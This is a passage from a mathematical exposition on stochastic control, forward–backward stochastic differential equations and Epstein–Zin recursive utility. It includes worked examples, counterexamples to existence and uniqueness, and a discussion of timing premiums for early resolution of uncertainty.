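H(X, a, p, q) + ½S(σ(X, a) − σ(X, u))² ≥ H(X, u, p, q).

Suppose a machine that is on (a = 1) or off (a = 0) earns 0.7 per unit of time while on but makes the state fluctuate, with dX = a dW, X_0 = 0 and a final cost of ½X_T². Running it raises the expected final cost by 0.5 per unit of time, so it is optimal to leave it on, for a net gain of 0.2 per unit of time. With the machine always on, p = X and q = 1, so H = a − 0.7a. This is 0.3 for on and 0 for off, so minimizing H would wrongly reject the optimal plan. Here S = 1, so the correction adds 0.5 to the value for off, which then exceeds the 0.3 for on.

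S can differ from ∂²V/∂x² because S measures the effect of displacing the state while later actions stay fixed. In the worked example, S = G throughout, while ∂²V/∂x² equals P(t), which is smaller because the controller responds to the displacement.

With several state variables, S is a matrix. If the state is a function, such as the temperature along a rod, S is an operator on functions, and *Peng's Maximum Principle for Stochastic Partial Differential Equations* (2021) identifies the equation for S as the main obstacle to extending the theorem. Hu and colleagues study such states when the controller can also intervene suddenly. In their example of heat flow with a three-point control set, it is optimal to intervene suddenly only at the final date, and only if the state has crossed a threshold.

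### When the two equations have no solution

Substituting u = −p in the worked example gives

dX = −p dt + σ dW,  dp = q dW,  with X_0 given and p_T = G X_T.

The state equation now contains p, and the final value of p depends on the state, so neither equation can be solved first. Together, the forward equation and the BSDE form a coupled forward–backward stochastic differential equation (FBSDE). Pham shows that the same substitution produces a coupled FBSDE whenever the sufficiency theorem applies.

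Lipschitz coefficients guarantee a unique solution to a BSDE over any horizon, but not to a coupled FBSDE. *Fully coupled drift-less Forward and backward Stochastic Differential Equations* (2021) credits this discovery to Antonelli. Consider

dX = Y dt,  −dY = X dt − Z dW,  with Y_T = −X_T.

Taking expectations leaves x′ = y and y′ = −x, whose solutions move around a circle. The final condition then requires

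Y_0 (cos T + sin T) = X_0 (sin T − cos T).

At T = 3π/4, about 2.356, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is √2 X_0, so there is no solution unless X_0 = 0. For X_0 = 1, the required Y_0 rises from 0.22 at T = 1 to 2.69 at T = 2 and 17.8 at T = 2.3. *Fully coupled mean-field FBSDEs with jumps and related optimal control problems* (2018) uses the same pair of ordinary differential equations to show that its assumptions cannot simply be dropped.

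The system comes from a control problem with dX = u dt and cost E[½∫(u² − X²) dt + ½X_T²], where Y is minus the shadow price. Being far from 0 lowers the running cost but raises the terminal cost. An optimal plan exists when the horizon is short. At T = 3π/4, the controller can set u = 0 for a short time s and then follow the optimal plan for the remaining time, which gives a total cost of about −X_0²/(2s). This has no lower bound as s shrinks, so no plan is optimal. At T = π the equations have a solution again, but the cost still has no lower bound, so the solution is not an optimal plan.

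A system can also have no solution over any horizon, however short. *Existence, Uniqueness and Regularity of Decoupling Fields to Multidimensional Fully Coupled FBSDEs* (2013) gives the example dX = (σ_0 + Z) dW, dY = Z dW and Y_T = X_T, with σ_0 ≠ 0. X and Y are martingales with the same final value, so their dW coefficients must be equal. This requires Z = σ_0 + Z, which is impossible.

### Conditions that restore a solution

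Over a short enough horizon, repeated guessing converges as it does for a BSDE, provided the volatility does not depend too strongly on Z. For longer horizons one method requires the feedback between the equations to be self-correcting. Keyworth (2026), in *A Class of Coupled Forward-Backward Systems Under General Filtrations*, studies a state v that moves at speed r(λ), where λ is its shadow price:

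λ_t = E[ g(v_T) + ∫_t^T b(s, v_s) ds | F_t ].

Here g and b are marginal costs. Keyworth assumes that g never falls as v rises, that b strictly increases, and that the speed falls as the shadow price rises. With two solutions, write δ for the difference between them. The product rule for δλ·δv gives

E[δg·δv_T] + E ∫_0^T δb·δv dt = E ∫_0^T δλ·δr dt.

The left-hand side cannot be negative and the right-hand side cannot be positive, so both are zero and the two solutions coincide. In the example that fails at 3π/4, a higher Y makes X rise faster, so the feedback reinforces itself.

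To prove existence, Keyworth also assumes Lipschitz marginal costs and uses the method of continuation. This method starts with a linear system that has a known solution and changes its coefficients toward the desired ones in small steps, proving at each step that a solution still exists. The result holds for any finite horizon and any source of information, not only one generated by a Brownian motion.

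Monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary. *Two Equivalent Families of Linear Fully Coupled Forward Backward Stochastic Differential Equations* (2022) transforms some linear systems that violate it into equivalent systems that satisfy it.

The four-step scheme, which Jin Ma, Philip Protter and Jiongmin Yong published in 1994, looks instead for a function v with Y_t = v(t, X_t). It first solves z = σ(t, x, y, z) ∂v/∂x for z and then solves a partial differential equation for v. Next, it uses v to write the forward equation in terms of X alone, solves that equation, and computes Y and Z from X. In the worked example, v = P(t)x and the partial differential equation reduces to P′ = P². In the example that fails at 3π/4, the slope of v is tan(T − t − π/4), which becomes infinite when the time remaining, T − t, is 3π/4. When the volatility is σ_0 + Z, the first step fails at the final date because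 the slope there is 1. The original theorem requires that noise act in every direction of the state and that the coefficients be random only through X, Y and Z.

### Random coefficients

If the coefficients themselves depend on the past of W, P can no longer be an ordinary function of time. Pham illustrates this with an investor who wants her wealth X to come as close as possible to a random payment ξ, in the sense of minimizing E[(X_T − ξ)²]. If she holds an amount a in a share, then dX = (rX + μa) dt + σa dW, where μ is the share's average return above the interest rate r. Put λ = μ/σ. The shadow price is P(X − Q), where Q is the price of ξ and P solves

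−dP = [2rP − (λP + Λ)²/P] dt − Λ dW,  with P_T = 2.

The Riccati equation is now a BSDE with unknowns P and Λ. The investor holds the hedge for Q, plus (λ + Λ/P)/σ euros of the risky asset for each euro by which her wealth falls short of Q. The minimum expected squared error is ½P_0(X_0 − Q_0)². If r = 0, λ = 0.4 and T = 1, an investor who starts 10 euros short can reduce the expected squared error from 100 to about 85 by adding this second holding to the hedge.

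If λ is random, P falls when news arrives that later returns will be better. If the share price tends to rise at the same time, Λ is negative, and she holds less of the share today than she would based on λ alone.

The generator contains −Λ²/P, which is the risk penalty for an agent with relative risk aversion 2. The power change of variable from the section on quadratic generators therefore works here, and 1/P solves a linear BSDE. Riccati equations with several states, or with a direct control cost, generally can't be made linear this way. Bismut studied control with random coefficients in 1976, and Peng's *Backward stochastic differential equations and applications to optimal control* (1993) treated a generalized matrix Riccati equation as a BSDE.

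### Costs that depend on future costs

A spike in the volatility is harder to analyse when the objective is a BSDE solution, as in the previous section. In *A general stochastic maximum principle for optimal control problems*, Bahlali (2008) described the case with nonconvex actions and controlled volatility as an open problem that spike variation could not solve. He let the controller choose probability distributions over actions. These can always be averaged, so ordinary small changes suffice. But his model also averages the volatilities of the actions. For the machine above, this permits a volatility of 0.7 and a gain of 0.245 per unit of time, while no on-or-off rule gains more than 0.2. A condition for the averaged problem therefore need not hold for the original one.

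During a spike variation, Z changes by p(σ(a) − σ(u)), which does not become small as ρ shrinks. In 2017 Mingshang Hu showed that the method still works, obtaining a maximum principle by evaluating the generator at the shifted Z. *A global stochastic maximum principle for forward-backward stochastic control systems* (2026) uses a change of probability measure to extend the theory to convex generators that grow quadratically in Z and to unbounded terminal conditions.

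Linear dynamics and quadratic costs allow more explicit answers. Li and Yong (2026), in *Stochastic Optimal Linear Quadratic Controls with A Recursive Cost Functional*, define the cost as the starting value of

−dY = (αY + βZ + c(X, u)) dt − Z dW,

where c and the final cost are quadratic and α and β are not random. The difficulty is to define Y at all. If the integral of u² has only a finite mean, the same is true of the costs, and the Pardoux–Peng theorem needs a finite mean square. Li and Yong use the explicit formula for linear BSDEs instead. Their costs are bounded below, so the formula always gives a number or plus infinity, and they admit the controls for which it is finite.

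They prove that an optimal control exists for a given starting state if and only if a coupled FBSDE has a solution, and that an optimal feedback rule for all starting states corresponds to a Riccati equation. The coefficient β acts like a belief that the noise has drift β. In the worked example with α = 0, the best push becomes

u = −P(t)(X + βσ(T − t)),

so the controller corrects in advance for the drift she expects. With β = 0.4 and the earlier numbers she starts at rate −1.1 instead of −1.

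A change of variables turns the problem into a classical one without α and β. But the classical problem's optimal control might have an infinite cost in the original problem, so Li and Yong solve the original problem directly.

*Stochastic Optimal Linear Quadratic Controls with A Recursive Cost Functional in Infinite Horizon* (Li and Yong, 2026) does establish an equivalence with a modified classical problem over an infinite horizon. The equivalence requires a control that keeps the discounted total of X² and u² finite, after weighting outcomes for β. If β = 0 and X grows at 2 per cent a year whatever the controller does, X² grows at 4 per cent, so the discount rate must exceed 4 per cent.

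## Recursive utility in continuous time

The usual model of choice over time, discounted expected utility, adds up the satisfaction that a person expects from consumption at every date:

V_t = E[ ∫_t^T e^{−δ(s−t)} u(c_s) ds | F_t ].

Here c is the rate of consumption, u is an increasing concave function and δ is the discount rate. The curvature of u determines both how much the agent dislikes risk and how much she dislikes consumption that varies over time. For example, u(c) = −1/c gives the agent with relative risk aversion 2 from the section on quadratic generators, who valued a coin toss between 50 and 150 at 75. If she does not discount, she also values alternating years of 50 and 150 the same as a steady 75. In real people, the two attitudes need not be linked. A student may happily live on little now because she expects a good salary later, and still refuse every bet.

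The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, measures a person's willingness to shift consumption over time. It is the percentage by which the ratio of later to present consumption rises when the return on saving rises by one per cent. Under discounted expected utility, if u is a power function with relative risk aversion γ, then ψ equals 1/γ.

### From Koopmans to Epstein and Zin

In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans studied people who face no risk and whose utility satisfies V_t = W(c_t, V_{t+1}). The function W, which Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey later named the aggregator, combines present consumption with the utility of everything that follows. With risk, V_{t+1} is random, and the person must reduce it to a single number today. Epstein showed in 1983 that if people rank whole consumption streams by expected utility, Koopmans' axioms allow little more than a discount rate that depends on consumption.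 One curve still determines attitudes toward both risk and substitution over time.

David Kreps and Evan Porteus had already taken another route in 1978, for a finite number of periods. Their agent applies expected utility one period at a time, to next period's utility. In 1989 Epstein and Stanley Zin put this into a general form:

V_t = W(c_t, m(V_{t+1})).

The agent first works out the certainty equivalent m of future utility and then combines it with present consumption. The best-known version, which Philippe Weil also developed, is

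V_t^ρ = (1 − β) c_t^ρ + β (E[V_{t+1}^{1−γ} | F_t])^{ρ/(1−γ)},  with ρ = 1 − 1/ψ,

where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Changing γ alters the treatment of risk and leaves the ranking of riskless streams as it was. If γ = 1/ψ, the powers cancel and discounted expected utility returns.

### One coin or many, early or late

In *Stochastic Differential Utility*, Duffie and Epstein (1992) compare three programmes with the same consumption up to date 1. In programme A, a single coin tossed at date 1 decides whether consumption is low or high for the rest of life. In programme B, a separate coin decides consumption in each later period, and the consumer sees every result at date 1. Programme C is the same as B, except that she sees each result only when its period begins.

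A version with two uncertain years can be computed by hand. Consumption in each year is 50 or 150, and β = 1/2, so both years have equal weight. The table shows the guaranteed yearly consumption that a person with γ = 2 would accept instead of each programme.

| Programme | ψ = 1/2 (additive) | ψ = 2 | ψ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one coin for both years | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| B: two coins, both seen in the first year | 75 | 83.2 | 68.0 |
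| C: two coins, seen one by one | 75 | 79.0 | 70.6 |

With γ = 2 and ψ = 2, the second coin in programme C is worth 75 while its result is unknown. If the first year brings 50, utility is (½√50 + ½√75)² = 61.9, and if it brings 150, utility is 109.3. The certainty equivalent of these two values is 79.0. In programme B, one low and one high year give a utility of 93.3 once she has seen both coins. She therefore faces 50, 93.3, 93.3 or 150 with equal probability, and their certainty equivalent is 83.2.

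Separate coins reduce the risk that both years are bad but also make consumption uneven. For the additive agent the two effects cancel exactly. The agent with ψ = 2 does not mind unevenness much, so she prefers B and C to A. She prefers B to C because once she knows a coin's result, it only makes consumption uneven, which bothers her less than risk. She would give up 5 per cent of consumption in both years to move from C to B. An agent with ψ = 1/4 minds unevenness more than risk and would rather not know the results early. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) recall in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* that an Epstein–Zin agent prefers early resolution exactly when γ > 1/ψ. She cannot act on the information in any of these programmes, so the preference is for knowing itself.

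### Letting the periods shrink

Duffie and Epstein turn the recursion into a differential equation by shortening the periods. Take periods of length h and set β = e^{−δh}. Solving the Epstein–Zin recursion for the certainty equivalent of next period's utility gives, for small h,

m(V_{t+h}) ≈ V_t − f(c_t, V_t) h,  where f(c, v) = (δ/ρ)(c^ρ − v^ρ)/v^{ρ−1}.

Other choices of W give other functions f in the same way. Without risk, the equation is dV = −f(c, V) dt. Dumas, Uppal and Wang (1997) report in *Efficient Intertemporal Allocations with Recursive Utility* that Epstein derived this case from five axioms in 1987.

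With Brownian noise, utility moves over a short period by μh on average, plus or minus Z√h. If m comes from expected utility with a function H, meaning that H(m(V)) is the expected value of H(V), then Itô's formula gives

m(V_{t+h}) ≈ V_t + μh + ½A(V_t)Z²h,  with A = H″/H′.

Duffie and Epstein call A the variance multiplier. It is negative for a risk-averse m. For H(v) = v^{1−γ}/(1−γ) it is −γ/v. Setting the two expressions for m(V_{t+h}) equal determines the drift μ, and the result is a BSDE:

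−dV = [f(c, V) + ½A(V)Z²] dt − Z dW.

The solution of the BSDE is stochastic differential utility. El Karoui and colleagues put a minus sign before the A term, so their A is the negative of the one here. Duffie and Epstein do not justify several exchanges of limits in the derivation, and they treat the BSDE as the definition of utility instead of a theorem.

The equation has an explicit solution in a simple case. Let ψ = 1, for which f becomes δv ln(c/v), and let consumption follow dc = c(μ dt + σ dW) for ever. Trying V = c e^k gives

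k = (μ − ½γσ²)/δ.

With μ = 0.02, σ = 0.02, δ = 0.02 and γ = 10, k is 0.9, compared with 1 without risk. This agent would give up 9.5 per cent of her consumption at every date to remove all risk.

The BSDE also shows that the two attitudes separate only partly. Suppose two agents have the same f, but one has a lower A. They assign the same utility to every riskless stream, because Z is then zero. For a risky stream, the agent with the lower A has the smaller generator, so the comparison theorem gives her the lower utility. If the other agent prefers a riskless stream to a risky one, so does she. But f also influences attitudes to risk. Duffie and Epstein show that if A = 0 and f is concave in consumption, the agent still prefers receiving the expected consumption at each date to the risky stream.

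### Removing the variance multiplier

Utility matters only for the ranking it produces, so any increasing function of V will do equally well. Choose φ with φ″ = Aφ′ and let Y = φ(V). By Itô's formula, the terms in Z² cancel, as they did for exponential utility, and

Y_t = E[ ξ + ∫_t^T g(c_s, Y_s) ds | F_t ],  with g(c, φ(v)) = φ′(v) f(c, v).

Duffie and Epstein credit the change of variable to *PDE solutions of stochastic differential utility* (Duffie and Lions, 1992). The change removes Z from the generator, so the Lipschitz theorem applies if the new generator g is Lipschitz in Y. The agent's risk aversion is unchanged, but it is now part of g. This makes the equation easier to solve, though g is harder to interpret than f and A.

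Duffie and Epstein give three main examples. For additive utility, g(c, y) = u(c) − δy. Hirofumi Uzawa's utility has g(c, y) = u(c) − δ(c)y, so that consumption today affects how heavily the agent discounts everything after it. The Uzawa agent is indifferent between programmes B and C, because she still maximizes the expectation of a function of the whole stream, but in general not between A and B. For the Kreps–Porteus case, which is the continuous-time form of Epstein–Zin utility, φ(v) = v^{1−γ}/(1−γ) and

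g(c, y) = δ (c^ρ/ρ) [(1−γ)y]^{1−1/θ} − δθy,  with θ = (1−γ)/ρ.

When γ = 1/ψ, θ is 1, the bracket drops out and utility is additive again. Otherwise g is convex in y if γ > 1/ψ and concave if γ < 1/ψ. Convexity gives a preference for early resolution, because the average of g over several possible utilities is then greater than g at their average. In general g is not Lipschitz. For consumption that depends on a Markov state, Duffie and Lions prove existence through a partial differential equation.

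Duffie and Epstein also explain why A = −γ/v is so common. If doubling both arguments of f doubles f, and A is a constant divided by v, then multiplying two consumption streams by the same number does not change which one the agent prefers. Rich and poor agents with the same parameters would then divide their wealth between assets in the same proportions.

An infinite horizon has no final date from which to solve backward, so Duffie and Epstein, with Costis Skiadas, take the limit of the utilities for increasingly long finite horizons. This limit need not equal the expected integral of f over the infinite future. For example, if f = 1 − v and terminal utility is 0, utility with s years left is 1 − e^{−s}, which tends to 1. But f is zero when v = 1, so its integral over the infinite future is 0 instead of 1.

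### Preferences that choices cannot reveal

Many people's choices between gambles violate expected utility. In the Allais paradox, changing an outcome that two gambles have in common reverses people's preference between them. In 1982 Mark Machina proposed replacing expected utility by any rule that depends smoothly on the probabilities, and any such rule can serve as the certainty equivalent m.

Duffie and Epstein show that, under Brownian information, replacing the expected-utility certainty equivalent with a general smooth rule m has no observable effect. Let M(y, x) measure the effect on m of moving a little probability from a sure amount x to another amount y. The variance multiplier A(x) is the second derivative of M in y, taken at y = x, and m enters the BSDE only through A. For any such m, one can choose an H with H″/H′ = A. An agent who uses the expected-utility rule with this H makes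 the same choices among consumption streams, so data on asset prices from a model driven by Brownian motion could not distinguish the two agents.

One rule values a positive gamble x at E[√x]/E[1/√x], while the logarithmic rule values it at exp(E[ln x]). Soo Hong Chew studied rules like the first one, which does not satisfy expected utility. For a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and 100 otherwise, the first rule gives 47.9 and the logarithmic rule gives 63.1. But the two rules agree exactly on every toss of a fair coin, and both have A(v) = −1/v. An agent who learns only from Brownian motion faces, at each instant, a tiny fair toss around a utility level she knows. Machina's theory differs from expected utility when someone adds a small gamble to a large risk she already bears, which never happens in the recursion.

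This equivalence concerns only the certainty equivalent. The agent whose m comes from expected utility does not maximize expected utility over whole streams, and she can still rank programmes A, B and C differently.

The two rules differ in how they treat sudden events. Suppose an event with a 1 per cent chance per year would cut the agent's utility from 100 to 25. The expected loss is 0.75 a year. By the formula that Duffie and Epstein conjecture for jumps, this risk lowers the generator by 1.5 under the square-root rule and by 1.39 under the logarithmic rule. Choices involving such events still reveal only M, and many Machina rules have the same M. To learn the whole of m, one would have to offer gambles that pay random amounts at a known date, since the risk in these is not small when the payment arrives.

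The result also requires smoothness. Some people may treat any departure from certainty as a loss in itself, and so demand compensation for a small bet in proportion to its size instead of the square of its size. Uzi Segal and Avia Spivak call this first-order risk aversion. Rank-dependent utility, which gives the worst outcomes more weight than their probability, generally has this property. Such an agent might demand a tenth of the size of each fair toss as compensation. She would then demand 1 in total for a hundred tosses of size 0.1, and 10 for ten thousand tosses of size 0.01, which have the same total variance. As the tosses become smaller with total variance fixed, the total compensation grows without limit. Duffie and Epstein sketch a different penalty based on local time, which measures how long the utility process stays near a given level, but they offer only a formal calculation.

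### Generators that keep Z

A charge proportional to exposure has a finite total if the charge for each toss shrinks with h instead of √h. This gives the generator f(c, Y) − κ|Z|, one of the wider class f(t, c, Y, Z) that El Karoui and colleagues use to extend recursive utility. No function of Y can remove the |Z| term by a change of variable, because Itô's formula produces only Z² terms. In the example with ψ = 1, adding this charge changes k to

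k = (μ − κσ − ½γσ²)/δ.

With κ = 0.1, the charge lowers k by 0.1, as much as γ = 10 does. If the volatility of consumption halves, the effect of κ halves and that of γ falls to a quarter, so an observer who saw choices at several levels of volatility could distinguish κ from γ.

The imaginary opponent from the section on control, who chooses discount rates and beliefs to make the agent's value as low as possible, also appears in work on recursive utility. Pierre-Yves Geoffard found the riskless version, and Dumas and colleagues extended it to risk. If A = 0 and f is concave in utility, the opponent chooses only a discount rate ν, and V is the lowest expected discounted total he can reach of the felicity function

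F(c, ν) = max over u of [f(c, u) + νu].

The optimal discount rate is ν = −∂f/∂V. When ψ = 1, it equals δ(1 + ln(V/c)), so someone who expects to be much better off later discounts the future more heavily.

If γ is positive, the opponent can also give the noise a drift q. The charge for risk satisfies

−½γZ²/V = min over q of [qZ + q²V/(2γ)].

In the example with γ = 10, the minimum is at q = −0.2, which lowers the discount rate from ν = 0.038 by q²/(2γ) = 0.002 to 0.036. Under these beliefs consumption grows at 1.6 per cent instead of 2. Felicity is 0.02e^{0.9}c, and discounting it at 3.6 per cent while it grows at 1.6 per cent gives e^{0.9}c, the value found above. The general theorems do not cover this generator because it is not Lipschitz, but the calculation confirms the formula in this example.

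The interpretation depends on which form of the equation one starts from. The Kreps–Porteus generator with its Z² term is jointly concave in V and Z, so the opponent minimizes. After the change of variable, the generator is convex for an agent who prefers early resolution of uncertainty, and the discount rate is chosen by maximization.

Dumas and colleagues use the minimum to simplify economies with many agents. A planner who divides consumption among agents with recursive utility would normally have to track a separate utility process for each agent. When the discount rates are also choice variables, a single value function for total welfare is enough.

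### How much is early information worth?

Epstein–Zin utility became popular in finance because it helps explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. In the long-run risk model of Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron (2004), average consumption growth changes slowly, so a small piece of bad news lowers expected consumption for years. An agent with γ > 1/ψ dislikes this slowly resolved risk and demands a high return on shares exposed to it.

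Epstein and colleagues asked what else this agent would do. Suppose she could learn her entire future consumption next month, without being able to change any of it. They call the largest fraction of consumption she would give up at every date for this the timing premium. For ψ = 1 and constant volatility, it is

1 − exp( −½(γ−1) · β²σ²/(1−β²) · [1 + φ²β²/(1−βa)²] ).

Here σ is the monthly volatility of consumption growth, φσ is the size of the monthly shocks to average growth, and a is the fraction of such a shock that remains a month later. Bansal and Yaron's values are σ = 0.0078, φ = 0.044, a = 0.979 and β = 0.998, which make the bracket 4.7. With γ = 10, the premium is 27 per cent. It would be 6.6 per cent if average growth never changed.

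For other values of ψ, Epstein and colleagues computed the premium numerically. They also studied Robert Barro's model of rare economic disasters, in which the risk of disaster is constant, and Jessica Wachter's, in which it changes slowly.

| Model | γ | ψ | Timing premium | Premium to remove all risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run risk, constant volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 29% | 56% |
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31% | 57% |
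| Disasters, constant risk | 4 | 2 | 18% | 29% |
| Disasters, slowly changing risk | 3 | 1 | 42% | 65% |

In the first row, risk leaves the agent with 44 per cent of the utility of a riskless path, and early information would raise this to 62 per cent. (Epstein and colleagues attribute between two-thirds and three-quarters of the cost of risk to late resolution. But the ratio they compute, which is 0.62 here, is the share of riskless utility that remains after early resolution.)

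Few people would give up a quarter of their lifetime consumption for news they cannot use. Epstein and colleagues consider several defences. Early knowledge might help with plans that the model leaves out, as Kreps and Porteus suggested, but nobody has described plans that would make it worth so much. Early knowledge might also relieve anxiety, but anxiety makes a gamble less attractive the longer one has to wait for its result, so the agent's willingness to accept it would change as the date approached. Recursive utility rules this out because it is time-consistent.

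Another defence, which Epstein has long held, treats the timing premium as a necessary drawback of separating γ from ψ. Introspection is then a weak guide to whether the premium is too large. Epstein and colleagues reply that the question is easier to answer because the information is useless, and that economists already judge values of γ by introspection.

Changing the parameters does not easily solve the problem. The premium is small if ψ is close to 1/γ, but with γ = 10 this requires ψ near 0.1. In Bansal and Yaron's model, values of ψ below 1 make the safe interest rate too high or too volatile. In Barro's model, they imply that share prices rise relative to dividends when the economy becomes more uncertain, contrary to the data. Disappointment aversion, which allows for Allais-type choices by penalizing outcomes below the certainty equivalent, roughly doubles the premium for independent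 growth shocks if the agent values a single period's risk as before.

Experiments point to smaller premiums. In *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty* (2017), Meissner and Pfeiffer used real-effort tasks so that the uncertainty concerned consumption, not income. On average, their subjects gave up 4.52 per cent of consumption to have all the uncertainty resolved immediately, mainly because a minority strongly preferred early resolution. The average is about 5 per cent in the published version (2022). Meissner and Pfeiffer also measured each subject's γ and ψ separately and calculated the timing premium that recursive utility implies, which was negatively correlated with the observed premium.

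The average is consistent with the theory, because an agent with γ = 7.5 and ψ = 1.5 who faces independent growth shocks would pay about 7 per cent. The negative correlation is more damaging, because the theory derives the timing premium from the same two parameters. But laboratory risks are small and end quickly, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to lifelong risks. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) cite both the thought experiment and the laboratory evidence as reasons to question how Kreps–Porteus preferences treat timing.

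Another objection to Epstein–Zin utility is that it violates stochastic impatience for all commonly used parameters. A stochastically impatient agent prefers a coin flip between a large prize now and a small one in a year to a coin flip between a small prize now and a large one in a year. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, prove that within a broad class of models, an agent has this preference if and only if γ and 1/ψ are sufficiently close. Pairing the large prize with the early date makes the good outcome better and the bad one worse, and an agent whose γ is far above 1/ψ dislikes this spread more than she likes receiving the large prize early.

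## When Epstein–Zin utility is well defined and what it recommends

The constants δ, γ and ψ determine an agent's utility only if the Epstein–Zin equation has exactly one solution. The normalized generator g from the previous section uses ρ = 1 − 1/ψ and θ = (1−γ)/ρ.

The last term of g, −δθy, only discounts, and a change of variable removes it. Let U_t = (1−γ)e^{−δθt}Y_t, which is never negative. Then

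U_t = E[ U_T + ∫_t^T δθ e^{−δs} c_s^ρ U_s^{1−1/θ} ds | F_t ].

If γ is above 1, Y is negative, so a larger U means a lower utility. The slope of the generator in U is

δ(θ−1) e^{−δs} c_s^ρ U_s^{−1/θ}.

This slope is unbounded unless θ = 1, the additive case. For other positive θ it becomes infinite as U approaches 0, and for negative θ as U grows, so the Lipschitz theorem does not apply.

For uniqueness, the sign of the generator's slope in U matters more than its size. If θ is below 1, the generator falls as U rises, and this one-sided condition still gives uniqueness. If θ is above 1, the generator rises infinitely steeply from zero, like √|Y|, whose equation had many solutions. If θ is negative, the integral is also negative, so U can be positive only if something positive remains at the final date.

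Without risk, the chain rule solves the equation for as long as U stays positive:

U_t^{1/θ} = U_T^{1/θ} + ∫_t^T δ e^{−δs} c_s^ρ ds.

| θ | Where it occurs | Fixed final date | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 1 lies between γ and 1/ψ | One utility if final consumption counts | No positive solution for U; interpretation disputed |
| Between 0 and 1 | γ lies between 1 and 1/ψ | One utility | One utility for every plan, possibly infinite |
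| Above 1 | 1/ψ lies between 1 and γ | One utility if final consumption counts, otherwise many | Many, of which one is "proper" for a wide class of plans |

All the entries for a fixed date also need conditions on the size of consumption. An agent with γ above 1 who prefers early resolution of uncertainty has γ > 1/ψ, so her θ is either negative or above 1, never in the easy case between 0 and 1. Bansal and Yaron's γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5 give θ = −27.

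### A fixed final date

Suppose the agent also values an amount c_T at the final date, with Y_T = c_T^{1−γ}/(1−γ). In 1999 Mark Schroder and Costis Skiadas proved that utility exists for plans whose consumption has finite moments of every order, positive and negative. For plans without a final amount, they let c_T tend to zero and took the limit to be the only utility. Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2021), in *Proper solutions for Epstein–Zin Stochastic Differential Utility*, point out that other utilities exist for these plans when θ is above 1.

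*Consumption investment optimization with Epstein-Zin utility in incomplete markets* (Xing, 2017) studies the case γ > 1 and ψ > 1, so θ is negative. It requires E∫c_s^{1−1/ψ}ds and E[c_T^{1−γ}] to be finite. The first condition limits how large consumption can be, and the second limits how often final consumption can be close to zero. For example, if γ = 3 and final consumption is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the second condition fails because the mean of 1/c_T² is infinite. Since θ is negative, the generator for U is also negative, so U_t lies between 0 and the forecast of U_T.

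Matoussi and Xing (2018), in *Convex duality for Epstein-Zin stochastic differential utility*, removed several technical conditions by pairing the investor's problem with a minimization over state price densities. A state price density gives the price today of one euro in each future state, per unit of probability. One of their theorems assumes that the interest rate and the squared reward for risk are bounded and that θ ≤ 1, which means either γψ ≥ 1 with ψ > 1 or γψ ≤ 1 with ψ < 1.

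Well-posedness also requires that small changes in the data have small effects. In *Stability of the Epstein-Zin Problem*, Monoyios and Mostovyi (2023) proved that, for γ > 1 and ψ > 1, optimal consumption, wealth and utility converge to those of the original market as simultaneous changes in the interest rate, returns and volatilities shrink to zero. They assume that each nearby market has a state price density D with finite E∫D_s^{1−ψ}ds, and that the original problem and its dual have solutions with equal values. The condition on D also guarantees Xing's first condition for every affordable plan. The condition on D always holds in a market with constant coefficients, because a lognormal D has finite moments of every order.

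The final date may be random, like a date of death. For γ and ψ above 1, *Epstein-Zin Utility Maximization on a Random Horizon* (2019) proves existence and uniqueness under stronger integrability conditions, including a finite discounted mean of ∫c_s^{2(1−1/ψ)}ds up to the random date.

### Several utilities for one plan

Over an infinite horizon there is no final amount, and the natural replacement is to require that E[U_T] tend to zero as T grows, which economists call a transversality condition. For θ between 0 and 1, Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2022) proved in *The infinite-horizon investment–consumption problem for Epstein–Zin stochastic differential utility. II* that every consumption plan has exactly one utility, if infinite values are allowed.

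For θ above 1 they found infinitely many utilities for every nonzero plan. Take γ = 3 and ψ = 1/2, so that θ = 2 and the generator contains √U, and let consumption be 1 for ever. For every date T,

U_t = (e^{−δt} − e^{−δT})² until T, and 0 afterwards,

is a solution. It ignores everything consumed after T. With δ = 0.02 and T = 50, U_0 is 0.40, whereas the solution that ignores nothing has U_0 = 1. Since U falls as consumption rises, the first solution gives a steady consumption of 1 the utility that the second gives to 1.58. With T = 0, it gives the plan the utility of unlimited consumption.

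Herdegen and colleagues keep only solutions they call proper, in which utility is nonzero whenever the expected total of future c^{1−γ} is positive. In the example, only the solution with T = ∞ is proper. Choosing the best solution for each plan would give every plan utility 0 if γ is above 1, so it could not rank them. Choosing the worst has the same problem if γ is below 1.

Their theorems compare c^{1−γ} at each date with its expected future total. A plan has exactly one proper utility if the ratio of the two stays between two positive constants, and still does when later dates get slightly more weight, growing as e^{νt} for some ν > 0. A plan that consumes a constant fraction of wealth meets this condition if the expected total is finite, because the ratio is then constant. A plan has at least one proper utility if consumption is right-continuous and c^{1−γ} lies below some process that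 meets the same condition. For γ below 1, an agent who consumes nothing for a year and then resumes has a ratio of zero during that year, so the theorems show that her plan has a proper utility but not that it has only one.

### The argument over negative θ

When θ is negative, no positive U solves the infinite-horizon equation, because the equation's right-hand side is negative. Many economists instead work with Y, solve the equation between any two finite dates, and require Y not to grow too fast. If γ = 3, ψ = 1.5 and consumption is always 1, then θ is −6 and the natural solution is Y = −1/2 at every date.

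In *The infinite-horizon investment–consumption problem for Epstein–Zin stochastic differential utility. I*, Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2022) object that this value is a bubble. In discounted form it is −½e^{0.12t} when δ = 0.02. Consumption contributes a positive amount at every date, but the total is negative because the term carried over from later dates is negative and grows in magnitude by 12 per cent a year. They regard such a value as economically meaningless and say this casts doubt on long-run risk models with γ and ψ above 1.

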